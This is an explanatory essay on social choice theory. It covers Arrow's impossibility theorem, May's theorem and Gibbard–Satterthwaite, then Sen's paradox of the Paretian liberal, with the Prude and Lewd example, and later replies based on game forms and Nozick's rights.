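# Sen's and Maskin's theorems on social choice and the limits of fairness criteria

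## Fairness criteria for collective decisions and Arrow's theorem

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. The group may be an electorate, a committee or a whole society, and the decision may concern who holds an office, which law to pass or how to share out income. The Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda began the subject in eighteenth-century France by studying particular voting methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the subject grew rapidly in the twentieth century with the work of Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black.

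Arrow, an American economist, wrote down properties that any reasonable method ought to have and asked which methods have all of them. In 1950 he published his answer: no method that uses only people's rankings has all of them when there are at least three options.

Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, won the Nobel prize in economics in 1998. Eric Maskin, an American economist and former doctoral student of Arrow's, shared the prize in 2007. Both have spent much of their careers on what follows from Arrow's result. Sen proved that even very small personal rights can clash with unanimous preference, and worked out what changes when a method may use more information about people's welfare. Maskin proved theorems about when majority rule is consistent, about which methods still work when people act strategically, and about a set of criteria, weaker than Arrow's, that singles out one way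 of ranking by points.

### Alternatives, profiles and rules

An alternative is one of the options a group must choose from. In *Kenneth Arrow's Contributions to Social Choice Theory*, Maskin gives the example of a town considering whether to build a bridge across its river. Suppose the alternatives are a bridge, a ferry and a tunnel, and each resident ranks them from best to worst.

Arrow assumed that such a ranking is complete and transitive. A complete ranking places one of any two alternatives above the other or ranks them equally. If the ranking is transitive, a resident who puts the bridge above the ferry and the ferry above the tunnel also puts the bridge above the tunnel. A ranking doesn't show how strongly someone feels, so a resident who would be heartbroken to lose the bridge and one who barely cares can submit the same ranking.

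A profile lists every person's ranking of the alternatives. There are 13 ways to rank three alternatives, counting rankings with ties, so three residents can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). The domain of a rule is the set of profiles it must handle. A domain is unrestricted if it includes every possible profile.

A social welfare function turns every profile in its domain into one ranking for the group, possibly with ties, while a social choice rule only picks the best alternative or alternatives. Most elections need only a social choice rule because they only have to determine who wins. Maskin (2024) explains in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition* that Arrow wanted the full ranking as a contingency plan, so that if a town chooses a bridge and the riverbed turns out to be too soft, it can move to the next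 alternative on its list without another vote.

### Seven criteria

Seven criteria do most of the work in this field. In the table, x and y stand for any two alternatives.

| Criterion | What a rule must do | Why a group might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Give an answer at every possible profile | Nobody knows in advance what people will prefer |
| Pareto principle | Rank x above y if everyone prefers x to y | It is hard to see whom the opposite ranking would serve |
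| Non-dictatorship | Never let one person's strict preferences settle the group's ranking at every profile | A collective decision should depend on more than one person |
| Independence (IIA) | Rank x against y using only how each person ranks x against y | A candidate with no chance should not decide which of two others wins |
| Anonymity | Give the same result if people exchange rankings with one another | Everyone's vote should count the same |
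| Neutrality | Swap alternatives in the group's ranking if they swap places in everyone's | No alternative should have a built-in advantage |
| Positive responsiveness | Never lower x against y when x gains on y in people's rankings, and break a tie between them in favour of x | Extra support should help, and should be able to settle a tie |

Non-dictatorship is a very weak condition. Maskin (2009) pointed out in *The Arrow Impossibility Theorem* that a rule letting two people out of a million decide everything would satisfy it. Democracies normally insist on anonymity, which also rules out dictators. When there are more than two alternatives, Maskin's 2024 version of positive responsiveness applies only to profiles in which everyone ranks x or y first, because some familiar voting methods ignore everything below a voter's first choice and would otherwise fail it.

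With only two alternatives, the criteria point to a single rule. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule for two alternatives that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. The reasoning is short. Suppose that the town has an even number of residents and must choose between a bridge and a ferry. By anonymity, only the head-count matters. If the town splits evenly, neutrality forces a tie, because exchanging the words "bridge" and "ferry" leaves the count as it was. Let one resident now switch to the bridge. By positive responsiveness the bridge goes ahead, and further switches in its favour keep it there. (With an odd number of residents a similar argument starts from the two closest splits.)

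May's theorem is a very strong defence of majority rule, but it applies only to choices between two alternatives. Most of the common voting methods also reduce to majority rule in that case, as Maskin notes, so the choice between them matters only when there are three or more alternatives.

### Three voting methods and where each fails

The natural way to extend majority rule is to take the alternatives in pairs and rank x above y whenever more people prefer x to y. Condorcet found the trouble with this in 1785. Three residents are enough to show it:

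| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Bridge | Ferry | Tunnel |
| Ben | Ferry | Tunnel | Bridge |
| Cara | Tunnel | Bridge | Ferry |

Ann and Cara prefer the bridge to the ferry, and Ann and Ben prefer the ferry to the tunnel. A transitive ranking for the town would then have to place the bridge above the tunnel, but Ben and Cara prefer the tunnel to the bridge. In this Condorcet cycle, every alternative loses to another by two votes to one, so majority voting produces no transitive group ranking.

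The order of voting then decides the result, so whoever sets the order can choose the winner. If the three voters first choose between the bridge and the ferry and then put the winner against the tunnel, they end up with the tunnel. If they start with the ferry against the tunnel, they get the bridge, and if they start with the bridge against the tunnel, they get the ferry.

Arrow's 1950 paper, *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, used the same pattern with three other alternatives: disarmament, cold war and hot war. Arrow thought the problem appeared in a pure form in Congress, where members had been choosing among no federal aid to schools, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools. According to Maskin, Arrow had rediscovered the cycle while thinking about how shareholders with different beliefs could agree on a production plan. He assumed that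 something so simple must already be well known, and learned about Condorcet only from his readers.

Pairwise majority rule therefore fails unrestricted domain, since it gives no ranking at some profiles, but it satisfies the other six criteria. Two widely used methods, plurality rule and instant runoff, always produce a ranking but violate independence. Under plurality rule, which Britain and most American states use, the alternative with the most first places wins. Under instant runoff, the alternative with the fewest first places drops out, its supporters' votes pass to their next choice, and the process repeats until one alternative is left.

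One larger town is enough to show both failures. Maskin uses these percentages for three candidates in a primary election:

| Share of residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Bridge | Ferry | Tunnel |
| 35% | Tunnel | Ferry | Bridge |
| 25% | Ferry | Bridge | Tunnel |

The bridge wins under plurality rule, with 40% of first places. It also wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the ferry first and transfers its 25% to the bridge, so that the bridge beats the tunnel by 65% to 35%. Yet 60% of the town prefers the ferry to the bridge, and 65% prefers the ferry to the tunnel. This makes the ferry, which plurality rule ranks last, a Condorcet winner, meaning an alternative that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote.

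If the 35% who favoured the tunnel now move it to the bottom of their lists, they rank the ferry first, the bridge second and the tunnel third. No resident has changed their mind about the bridge against the ferry, but the ferry now has 60% of first places and wins under both methods. The town's ranking of the bridge and the ferry has reversed because some residents moved the tunnel, and this violates independence.

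In elections, this is called the spoiler effect. Maskin's example is Florida in the 2000 presidential election. George W. Bush beat Al Gore by fewer than 600 votes out of nearly six million, and Ralph Nader, who had no chance of winning, took almost 100,000. Most of Nader's voters would probably have chosen Gore if Nader had not run. Some might have stayed at home, but the margin was so thin that this uncertainty hardly matters.

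Independence is still the most contested of Arrow's criteria, partly because people use the name for two different conditions. In his lecture, Maskin stated it as the condition that the winner should stay the same if a losing candidate drops out. The criterion in the table instead compares two profiles over the same alternatives. In his 2024 paper, Maskin connects the two by treating an absent candidate as one whom every voter ranks last. Arrow seems to have mixed them up. He defended the criterion with the case of a candidate who dies after the votes are in, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the death changes the list of available candidates and not anyone's preferences.

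The encyclopedia also gives a substantive objection, taken from the political theorist Gerry Mackie. Voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln plausibly should not affect the choice between Bush and Gore, but Nader was on the ballot, and voters' opinions of him were as easy to observe as anything else in that election. Calling him "irrelevant" assumes what the criterion is supposed to establish. Maskin's later proposal, modified independence, lets a rule take some account of such opinions while still excluding spoilers.

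### Arrow's theorem

By Arrow's theorem, no social welfare function for a finite group of people and three or more alternatives can satisfy unrestricted domain, the Pareto principle, non-dictatorship and independence of irrelevant alternatives together. The theorem does not require anonymity, neutrality or positive responsiveness, so it does not depend on any strong notion of equality.

A group is decisive over a pair of alternatives if the town must rank one above the other whenever all the group's members do, whatever everyone else prefers. By the Pareto principle, the whole town is decisive over every pair. The proof starts with this group and narrows it to one resident.

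A group that can decide one pair of alternatives can decide every pair. Suppose a group gets the bridge ranked above the ferry even when everyone outside the group prefers the ferry. Now suppose its members all prefer the bridge to the tunnel. By independence, moving the ferry up or down people's lists cannot affect how the town ranks the bridge against the tunnel, so we can place the ferry between the two in every member's list and at the top of everyone else's. The group then gets the bridge ranked above the ferry. Everyone prefers the ferry to the tunnel, so the ferry ranks above the tunnel by the Pareto principle. By transitivity, the bridge ranks above the tunnel, however outsiders rank those two. A similar argument, moving the bridge instead of the ferry, shows that the group can get the tunnel ranked above the ferry. Repeating these moves covers every pair in both directions.

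Any decisive group with more than one member also contains a smaller decisive group. Suppose we split a decisive group into two blocs. One bloc has Ann's ranking from the cycle above, the other has Ben's, and everyone outside the group has Cara's. Both blocs prefer the ferry to the tunnel, so the town must rank the ferry above the tunnel. The next step depends on how the town ranks the bridge and the ferry.

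- If the town puts the ferry above the bridge, Ben's bloc has prevailed alone, since everyone else prefers the bridge.
- If it does not, the bridge is at least level with the ferry, and the ferry is above the tunnel, so the bridge is above the tunnel. Ann's bloc has then prevailed alone, since everyone else prefers the tunnel.

Either way, a smaller bloc has prevailed on one pair of alternatives against everyone else's opposition, so by the spreading argument it is decisive over every pair. The same reasoning lets us split that bloc repeatedly. Because the town has finitely many residents, the process ends with a dictator, a single person who is decisive over every pair.

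Cato calls the two steps field expansion and group contraction, and describes them as the standard route to the theorem. Piggins (2017) observes in *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems* that field expansion needs only strict preferences to be transitive, while group contraction needs ties to be transitive as well, as the case where the bridge and the ferry may be level shows. Letting ties be intransitive is not much of an improvement. The philosopher Allan Gibbard found that it leads to an oligarchy, a set of people who get their way whenever they all agree and each of whom can block any strict ranking that goes against their own. A single dictator is the special case of an oligarchy with one member.

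Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in the 1970s. It covers social choice rules that pick exactly one winner for every possible profile of individual rankings, and under which at least three alternatives can win, depending on the profile. Every such rule either has a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins, or has some profile at which a person can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

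In the larger town, a whole bloc of voters is tempted to misstate its preferences. Under plurality rule or instant runoff, the 35% who want a tunnel get the bridge, their last choice, if they vote honestly. If they all pretend to like the ferry best, they get the ferry.

### When the theorem binds

Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that meet its premises about the number of alternatives, the domain, the information used and the form of the output. Even for those rules, it guarantees only that something goes wrong at some profile. Arrow was explicit that the paradox need not occur in any given case, and how often it does occur is an empirical question about people's actual preferences. Some people have drawn much larger conclusions than Arrow proved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientist William Riker took the theorem to show that no coherent "will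 of the people" exists for a government to carry out.

The number of alternatives is the easiest premise to check. With two, majority rule satisfies all of Arrow's criteria.

A rule does not always need to handle every possible profile. If selfish people are dividing a pie, for example, nobody will prefer a smaller slice for themselves, so the rule can ignore profiles in which somebody does. Arrow accepted this, but he expected the difficulty to remain even when people care only about their own consumption. The proof above needs only enough variety in people's rankings of three alternatives to build the profiles it uses. A restriction therefore helps only if it excludes the troublesome patterns, such as the one that Ann, Ben and Cara form.

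Restricting the domain can also change what a criterion means. The encyclopedia gives the example of a committee of three that votes by majority. One member, Zelig, has no opinions and always copies the ranking of whoever sits next to him. Whatever Zelig strictly prefers therefore gets at least two of the three votes and wins. He is a dictator by Arrow's definition, although he has no influence on the outcome. This could not happen on an unrestricted domain, which would include profiles where both other members disagree with Zelig.

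The information premise allows only rankings. Suppose each resident instead grades the alternatives as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, and the town orders them by their median grade. If the number of residents is odd and at least three, this method satisfies all of Arrow's criteria, restated for grades. But if one person's "good" is another's "acceptable", and nobody knows how their scales correspond, the grades provide no more usable information than rankings, and a similar impossibility result holds. Arrow left out strength of preference because he saw no meaningful way to weigh one person's feelings against another's. Whether he was right is one of the main questions in Sen's work.

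Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, but its impossibility result mostly applies to a town that only wants a winner too. Maskin restates the theorem for rules that must name exactly one winner from any list of candidates, and the impossibility still holds. This is because a rule that picks a winner from every possible list, and keeps that winner when a loser drops out, already defines a ranking. A town that votes only once, on one fixed list, is still subject to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

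None of this settles which premise or criterion to give up. Arrow called his conditions "value judgments" and recognised that a group may sometimes have good reason not to impose all of them. Sen and Maskin gave different answers in their lectures on the theorem at Columbia on 11 December 2009. *The Arrow Impossibility Theorem* (Maskin and Sen, 2014) contains both lectures, a commentary by Arrow, and a longer essay supporting each position.

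Sen's essay, "The Informational Basis of Social Choice", is about what information a rule may use. Maskin's, written with the economist Partha Dasgupta, uses only rankings and considers restricted domains instead. Dasgupta and Maskin ask which rule satisfies the criteria on the widest range of domains if none can satisfy them at every profile, and they conclude that it is majority rule. Whenever another voting rule meets the criteria on some restricted class of rankings, majority rule does too, and it also meets them on some classes where the other rule fails.

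## Two readers and one book: Sen's theorem on rights and unanimity

None of the seven criteria protects anyone's private life. A town that decides by majority could vote on the colour of a resident's bedroom. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, started from the common complaint that society should leave such choices to the individual. If you want pink walls, or want to sleep on your belly, society should let you, even if most people would prefer otherwise. Sen turned this complaint into a very weak condition on rules and proved that no rule with an unrestricted domain can satisfy both this condition and the Pareto principle.

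Sen's example has two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the D. H. Lawrence novel that a British jury had cleared of obscenity ten years earlier. Later writers usually call the men Prude and Lewd. Prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but if one of them must, he would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would get more pleasure from the thought of Prude having to read it.

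| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Each alternative is a complete state of society, with everything except the book held fixed. "Nobody reads it" and "Prude reads it" therefore differ only in what Prude reads, and a liberal would leave that choice to him. By the same reasoning, Lewd should decide between "nobody reads it" and "Lewd reads it". The group's preferences then follow in three steps:

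1. Prude would rather not read the book, so by his right the group ranks "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it".
2. Lewd would rather read the book than leave it unread, so by his right the group ranks "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by the Pareto principle the group ranks them in that order.

This is a cycle, so whatever the group chooses, it ranks another option higher. If Prude reads the book, he has to read something he would rather not. If nobody reads it, Lewd loses the right to read what he likes. If Lewd reads it, both men would have preferred a different result.

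### The theorem and its proof

Sen stated the theorem for social decision functions, which are looser than social welfare functions. A social decision function turns every profile into group preferences that compare any two alternatives and leave at least one best alternative in every finite list. These preferences don't have to be transitive, but they can't contain a cycle. Sen proved that no social decision function satisfies unrestricted domain, the Pareto principle and minimal liberalism together. Minimal liberalism requires that at least two people each decide the group's ranking of at least one pair of alternatives. If such a person prefers either alternative in their pair to the other, so does the group, whatever anyone else prefers.

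Minimal liberalism requires rights for only two people and allows everyone else to have none. If it required rights for only one person, the theorem would fail, because a dictator decides every pair and dictatorship satisfies the other two conditions.

For the proof, suppose that one person decides between x and y and another decides between z and w. If the two pairs are the same, let the two people rank x and y in opposite orders. The group must then rank x above y and also y above x, which is impossible.

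If the two pairs share one alternative, the book example proves the theorem. "Nobody reads it" belongs to both men's pairs, and the Pareto principle ranks the other two alternatives. For a larger society, we only need to assume that everyone else also prefers "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", which an unrestricted domain allows.

If the pairs have no alternative in common, the cycle needs four alternatives and two unanimous preferences. Sen's walls and sleeping positions can supply them. Suppose that Dan and Eve live in the town that is thinking about a bridge, and consider four possible states of the town:

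| | Bridge | Dan's walls | Eve sleeps on |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Yes | Pink | Her back |
| y | Yes | White | Her back |
| z | No | White | Her back |
| w | No | White | Her belly |

Dan wants a bridge and pink walls, but he cares most about Eve sleeping on her belly, so he ranks the states w, x, y, z from best to worst. Eve wants a bridge and likes to sleep on her back, but she cares most about Dan having white walls, so she ranks them y, z, w, x. Dan decides between x and y, which differ only in his walls, so the social ranking puts x above y. Both prefer y to z, so y goes above z. Eve decides between z and w, which differ only in how she sleeps, so z goes above w. Both prefer w to x, so w goes above x, which makes the social ranking a cycle.

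The proof doesn't use the full strength of minimal liberalism. Geist's (2009) lecture slides, named *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* after Sen's paper, give a still weaker condition under which each right works in only one direction. Prude could have the right not to read the book without any right to read it, and the cycle would be the same. The only requirement is that the two rights don't favour the same alternative or count against the same one.

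### How it differs from Arrow's theorem

Arrow's proof changes where people rank alternatives and uses independence to carry a result from one profile to another. Sen's proof stays at a single profile, so it doesn't need independence. But his definition of a right includes something like it, because Lewd gets his way between "Lewd reads it" and "nobody reads it" regardless of where he ranks "Prude reads it". In *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, the economist Kotaro Suzumura (2007) quotes Allan Gibbard's observation that Sen gives each person a voice on only one pair of alternatives, but that this voice "is a strong one". Gibbard's version of the paradox, about two people choosing colours for their homes, starts from a different account of rights.

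Sen's theorem still holds when ties don't have to be transitive, but Arrow's does not. Suppose the group ranks x above y if everyone prefers x to y and calls the pair a tie otherwise. This rule satisfies all four of Arrow's criteria and never produces a cycle, but Arrow's theorem doesn't rule it out because its ties are not transitive. The rule is an oligarchy in Gibbard's sense, with everyone as a member. For Prude and Lewd, it ranks "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it" and calls the other two pairs ties. It gives neither man a right to anything, since each can only block the other's preferences. If we add the two rights, the cycle returns.

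Sen's conditions only cover comparisons between pairs, so, as Geist points out, a group can formally satisfy them and still name a winner despite the cycle. It can follow the three steps whenever it compares two alternatives, and pick "Prude reads it" whenever all three are available. But a right not to read a book gives little protection if it lapses when a third alternative is added. We can restate the conditions so that an alternative that loses to another, by right or by unanimity, can't be chosen from any list that contains both. Every alternative in the book example loses to another, so the group then has nothing it can choose. Suzumura states the conditions in this form from the start.

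Comparing how much different people gain or lose can avoid Arrow's impossibility result, but Sen (1999) argued in his Nobel lecture that it does not resolve his own. Lewd has a claim to choose what he reads because the reading is his own, and that claim would be no weaker if Prude's disgust were stronger than Lewd's enjoyment. The Pareto principle likewise depends on whether people agree, however strongly they feel.

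Suzumura disagreed with an earlier statement of this view. He showed that a modified right is compatible with the Pareto principle if people may exercise it only within limits set by John Rawls's idea of justice, which gives priority to whoever is worst off. The result is correct, but it makes the exercise of a right depend on welfare comparisons. Someone who thinks, as Sen does, that private choices shouldn't depend on such comparisons has no reason to accept it as a solution.

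### When the conflict arises

The cycle arises only when people have preferences about each other's private affairs. Suppose Prude and Lewd each care only about what they read themselves. Prude is then indifferent between "nobody reads it" and "Lewd reads it", and prefers both to reading it himself. Lewd puts "Lewd reads it" first and is indifferent between the other two. Given their rights, the group ranks "Lewd reads it" first, "nobody reads it" second and "Prude reads it" last. Their only unanimous preference, for "Lewd reads it" over "Prude reads it", fits this order.

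The same holds for any number of people. In a cycle that includes at least one unanimous preference, someone who doesn't care about other people's private affairs agrees with every unanimous step and every step they decide themselves, and is indifferent at every step someone else decides. Their own ranking would therefore have to be circular, which is impossible if it is transitive.

The conflict between rights and unanimity therefore arises only if everyone has some preference about somebody else's private affairs. A single neighbour who doesn't care who reads the book would break the unanimity. This makes the conflict much easier to imagine between two housemates than in a country of millions, where it is very unlikely unless we count only the people whom a decision directly concerns.

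Even when everyone has such preferences, there may be no conflict. If Lewd ranked "Lewd reads it" first, "Prude reads it" second and "nobody reads it" third, he would still have an opinion about Prude's reading, but the two men would no longer agree about anything that clashes with their rights. In the original example, each cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself, and the same is true of Dan and Eve.

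Saari and Petron (2019) read Sen's cycles as a sign that people's choices impose difficulties on others. One of their solutions lets a person choose between two outcomes only if the choice does not impose "strong negative externalities", meaning serious harm to other people. The book example partly supports their reading. When Prude exercises his right, he replaces Lewd's favourite outcome with Lewd's least favourite, and Lewd does the same to Prude when he exercises his own right.

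The difficulty is what to count as a cost. Hillinger and Lapham, two early critics, held that there is no general presumption in favour of individual freedom when one person's choice affects other people's welfare. Sen (1971), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, a two-page reply to them, answered that liberty would then protect only actions to which nobody objects. It would add nothing to the Pareto principle and would be no help to a minority, or to anyone who wanted to read a book or wear a dress that others disliked. He called this version of liberalism an "empty box". I think that Sen is right about this → 

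since people need a right mainly when somebody objects. Excluding meddlesome preferences from the domain would leave out the cases that rights are for. Geist makes a related point: the book example is so small and so easy to imagine that a restriction excluding it would be hard to justify.

### Which preferences should count

Sen concluded in 1970 that "in a very basic sense liberal values conflict with the Pareto principle", and he thought the Pareto principle, rather than liberal values, should be questioned. Economists had treated the principle as almost beyond dispute, and even as an expression of individual liberty. Sen's case against it rests on the reasons behind people's preferences. Prude and Lewd both want Prude to have the book, but Prude wants to keep it from Lewd, and Lewd wants to make Prude uncomfortable. They agree on the ranking, but not on any reason that would justify making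 Prude read the book. If they were choosing between a bridge and a ferry, there would be little reason not to follow their shared preference.

Geist explains a drawback of this argument. The rules that Arrow and Sen studied use only people's rankings, so if the reasons behind those rankings matter, the whole framework is in doubt. Reasons are also hard to observe, since Prude's ranking is the same whether he is a busybody or sincerely worries about how Lewd will behave after reading the book.

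In 1976 Sen proposed a version of the Pareto principle that avoids some of this difficulty by leaving part of the judgment to the people themselves. It separates the preferences a person has from those they want counted in the group's decision. A unanimous preference binds the group only when everyone wants it counted. In Suzumura's formal account, a person is "liberal" if they want only those of their preferences counted that are compatible with each person's preferences over that person's own protected pairs.

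Suppose that Lewd is liberal in this sense. The protected preferences rank "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it", and "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". Together they rank "Lewd reads it" above "Prude reads it". Lewd prefers the reverse, so he withdraws that preference. He keeps his preference for reading the book over leaving it unread, because it is consistent with the protected preferences. The Pareto principle no longer applies to the two men's shared preference for Prude reading the book rather than Lewd, so the cycle disappears and Lewd reads the book.

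Sen proved that one liberal person is enough to resolve the conflict between rights and unanimity, provided that the rights do not form a cycle. Craven (1982) notes in *Liberalism and Individual Preferences* that this person need not be one of the two with rights, because a third member of society can break the unanimity just as well. Suzumura stresses that liberals never withdraw preferences over their own protected pairs.

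But the theorem doesn't help if nobody is liberal, and Prude and Lewd, as Sen describes them, seem unlikely to set aside any of their own preferences. If both insist on counting all their preferences, the conditional principle is the same as the original one, and the cycle remains. Suzumura quotes Sen as saying that liberty may require leaving out parts of people's rankings and that "in some cases even the persons in question may agree with this". This wording leaves open that a society might sometimes have to discount a preference without the person's consent, and the theorem has no rule for doing so.

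Craven goes further and treats liberalism as a feature of people's preferences rather than of the rule. On this view, Prude is liberal towards Lewd if he adopts Lewd's preference about what Lewd reads. Such preferences can also make majority voting more consistent. With three people, three alternatives and every strict ranking equally likely, there is no majority winner in 1 case out of 18. If one person defers to a second over one pair, and a third defers to the first over another, the figure falls to 1 in 27.

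Craven argues that rights last only as long as enough people with political power support them. This is plausible as a claim about politics, and Sen himself suggested in 1970 that liberty may ultimately depend more on people respecting each other's choices than on rules. But Craven's claim doesn't answer the theorem, because a rule has to determine what happens when Prude does not defer to Lewd, and in that case Lewd has no right on Craven's account.

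Sen later took a less one-sided position. In his Nobel lecture, he held that liberty and unanimity have to be weighed against each other, and that a society should set priorities between them taking into account which trade-offs its members would endorse. This requires knowing people's political values as well as their desires. For example, Prude might want to keep the book from Lewd and still believe that a prude should not decide what other people read.

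## Two people choosing what to wear: replies to Sen's theorem

Sen's theorem shows that people's rights can conflict with a preference they all share. Rights can also conflict with each other, even when no shared preference is involved. Allan Gibbard's *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974) showed this with two people who each choose a colour. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) changed the example to shirts. Suppose Fay and Gus each own a white shirt and a blue one. Fay wants their shirts to match, and Gus wants them to differ.

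| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | Both white | Both blue | Fay white, Gus blue | Fay blue, Gus white |
| Gus | Fay white, Gus blue | Fay blue, Gus white | Both white | Both blue |

If a right is power over the group's ranking, as in Sen's theorem, Fay decides between any two outcomes that differ only in her shirt, and Gus does the same for his. This gives four steps:

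1. When Gus wears white, Fay prefers white, so "both white" ranks above "Fay blue, Gus white".
2. When Fay wears blue, Gus prefers white, so "Fay blue, Gus white" ranks above "both blue".
3. When Gus wears blue, Fay prefers blue, so "both blue" ranks above "Fay white, Gus blue".
4. When Fay wears white, Gus prefers blue, so "Fay white, Gus blue" ranks above "both white".

This is a cycle, and no step uses the Pareto principle. It needs more than minimal liberalism, because Fay and Gus each decide two pairs of outcomes instead of one. But if Gus decided only one pair, he could choose his shirt only when Fay wears white, for example, which would be an odd restriction.

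Gibbard also considered a weaker right, which applies only if a person prefers the same colour whatever the other one wears. Neither Fay nor Gus has such a preference, so the cycle disappears. The weaker right still conflicts with the Pareto principle. Suppose each prefers to wear white but cares more about the other wearing blue. By their rights they both end up in white, but each would prefer that they both wear blue.

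### What Gus controls

Suppose Fay and Gus get dressed at the same time, know nothing about each other's preferences, and each choose the shirt whose worst possible result is least bad. For Fay, the worst result of wearing white is her third choice, and the worst result of wearing blue is her fourth. The same is true for Gus, so both wear white.

This violates Gus's right under Sen's definition, since he prefers "Fay white, Gus blue" and that outcome was available. But nobody stopped him from wearing the blue shirt. Gaertner and his co-authors concluded that Sen's definition doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by a right to choose one's clothes.

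Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, trace the problem to the step where Sen's definition carries Gus's power over from a case with two possible outcomes to one where Fay has a choice too. If Fay's blue shirt is in the wash and Gus knows it, only two outcomes are possible and Gus can pick the one he prefers, so the definition fits. When Fay can choose too, Gus still controls the colour of his own shirt, but the outcome also depends on her. His right to choose his shirt is therefore one that lapses when a third alternative appears, although such a right seemed worthless in the book example.

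Pattanaik and Xu add a more radical objection. If Fay and Gus were both optimists and each chose the shirt with the best possible result, Fay would wear white and Gus blue. Their preferences and rights would be the same as before, but the outcome would be different. A rule that determines the outcome from preferences alone cannot account for this difference. The objection seems less damaging than the first, because a richer rule could also take account of how people behave when they are uncertain, a possibility Pattanaik and Xu mention.

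### Nozick's limits on what a group may choose

The philosopher Robert Nozick had already proposed keeping rights out of the group's ranking in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). On his view, people exercise their rights first, which fixes some features of the world, and the group then chooses among whatever is left. When Fay puts on white, she removes the two outcomes in which she wears blue, and Gus's choice removes one of the other two. Only one outcome is left, so the group has nothing to rank and there can't be a cycle.

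The economist Michael Farrell made a similar objection in 1976, quoted at length in Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara's *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (2003). Farrell thought a liberal would deny that there was any social choice to make between two states that differ only in one person's private affairs, rather than make that person decisive over them. He proposed treating such states as socially equivalent, but admitted that deciding which states count as equivalent would be a major political battle.

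In the book example, Prude declines to read the book, Lewd reads it, and the group has nothing left to decide, although both men would have preferred Prude to read it instead. Nozick's approach avoids the contradiction by applying the Pareto principle only to choices that rights leave open. This does little to refute Sen, who had himself concluded that the Pareto principle should sometimes give way. Nozick adds a different account of what a right is and a fixed order of priority, with rights first.

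Sen objected to the fixed priority because, if rights are absolute limits, nobody may commit a small violation, such as entering a house uninvited, to prevent a much larger one, such as an assault. In *Rights: Why do they matter, and to whom?* (1993), the economist Robert Sugden answers that whether such trade-offs are acceptable depends on why rights matter. If rights are terms that people would agree to live by, there are good reasons not to make these trade-offs.

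*Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996), by Dennis Mueller, also starts from an agreement, in this case a constitution that everyone accepts. Mueller finds that constitutional rights can conflict with unanimous preference too, but that such conflicts will be rare and do little harm if the drafters protected the right actions. That condition matters a lot, because drafters can't foresee every case, and the agreement doesn't help someone who later faces one of the rare conflicts.

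### Rights as permitted actions

Peter Gärdenfors (1981) and Gaertner and his co-authors used game theory to make the idea behind Nozick's reply precise. A game form lists the actions open to each person and the outcome of every combination of actions, but not anyone's preferences. A right is a set of permitted actions and limits on what others may do in response. Fay may wear white or blue, and nobody may punish her for either. On this account, someone violates her right by taking an action the rules forbid, and an outcome she dislikes is not in itself a violation.

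The shirt cycle remains in the game, but it is harmless there. At each of the four outcomes, either Fay or Gus would gain by changing shirts, in the same order as in the four steps above. So no pair of shirts is a Nash equilibrium, a set of actions in which no one can gain by changing only their own. This makes it hard to predict what Fay and Gus will wear, but both will still choose a shirt and so exercise their rights.

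The book example turns out differently. Pattanaik and Xu observe that with a single copy, the example doesn't really involve two private choices, because somebody has to decide who gets the book. If each man has a copy instead, there is a fourth outcome, in which both read it. It is natural to assume that Prude likes this outcome least and Lewd likes it most.

| | Lewd reads | Lewd doesn't read |
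|---|---|---|
| Prude reads | Prude's fourth choice, Lewd's first | Second choice of both |
| Prude doesn't read | Third choice of both | Prude's first choice, Lewd's fourth |

Whatever the other does, Prude does better by not reading the book and Lewd does better by reading it. So Lewd reads it alone, although both men would prefer Prude to read it alone. The economist Ben Fine pointed out in 1975 that this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each choose sensibly end up with a result that both like less than another possible one.

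With game forms, the two people's rights therefore no longer conflict in the shirt example, but Sen's conflict reappears in the book example as an inefficient equilibrium. According to Gotoh and her co-authors, defenders of the game form wanted a better account of what rights are and did not claim that the impossibility would disappear. Pattanaik, Rajat Deb and Laura Razzolini later found several natural versions of the impossibility for game forms.

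Sen's main answer, in 1992, was that somebody has to decide which actions to permit. He warned against being "too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'" and argued that the connection with social choice appears once we ask why the rules permit what they do. Gotoh and colleagues give an example that supports him, in which a smoker and a non-smoker share a public space and no convention settles whose claim comes first. One game form lets the smoker smoke regardless, and another lets the non-smoker forbid it. Both are valid game forms, and it is hard to see how anyone could choose between them without considering what smoke does to people's lungs.

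They also offer a way to make that choice. Everyone ranks pairs of an outcome and the procedure that produced it, so a person can care about how a decision was made as well as what it was. Gotoh and her co-authors prove when a society can use these rankings to select rules that leave each person free in purely personal matters. The problem is similar to Arrow's, since it involves combining individual rankings, but here they are used to choose rules.

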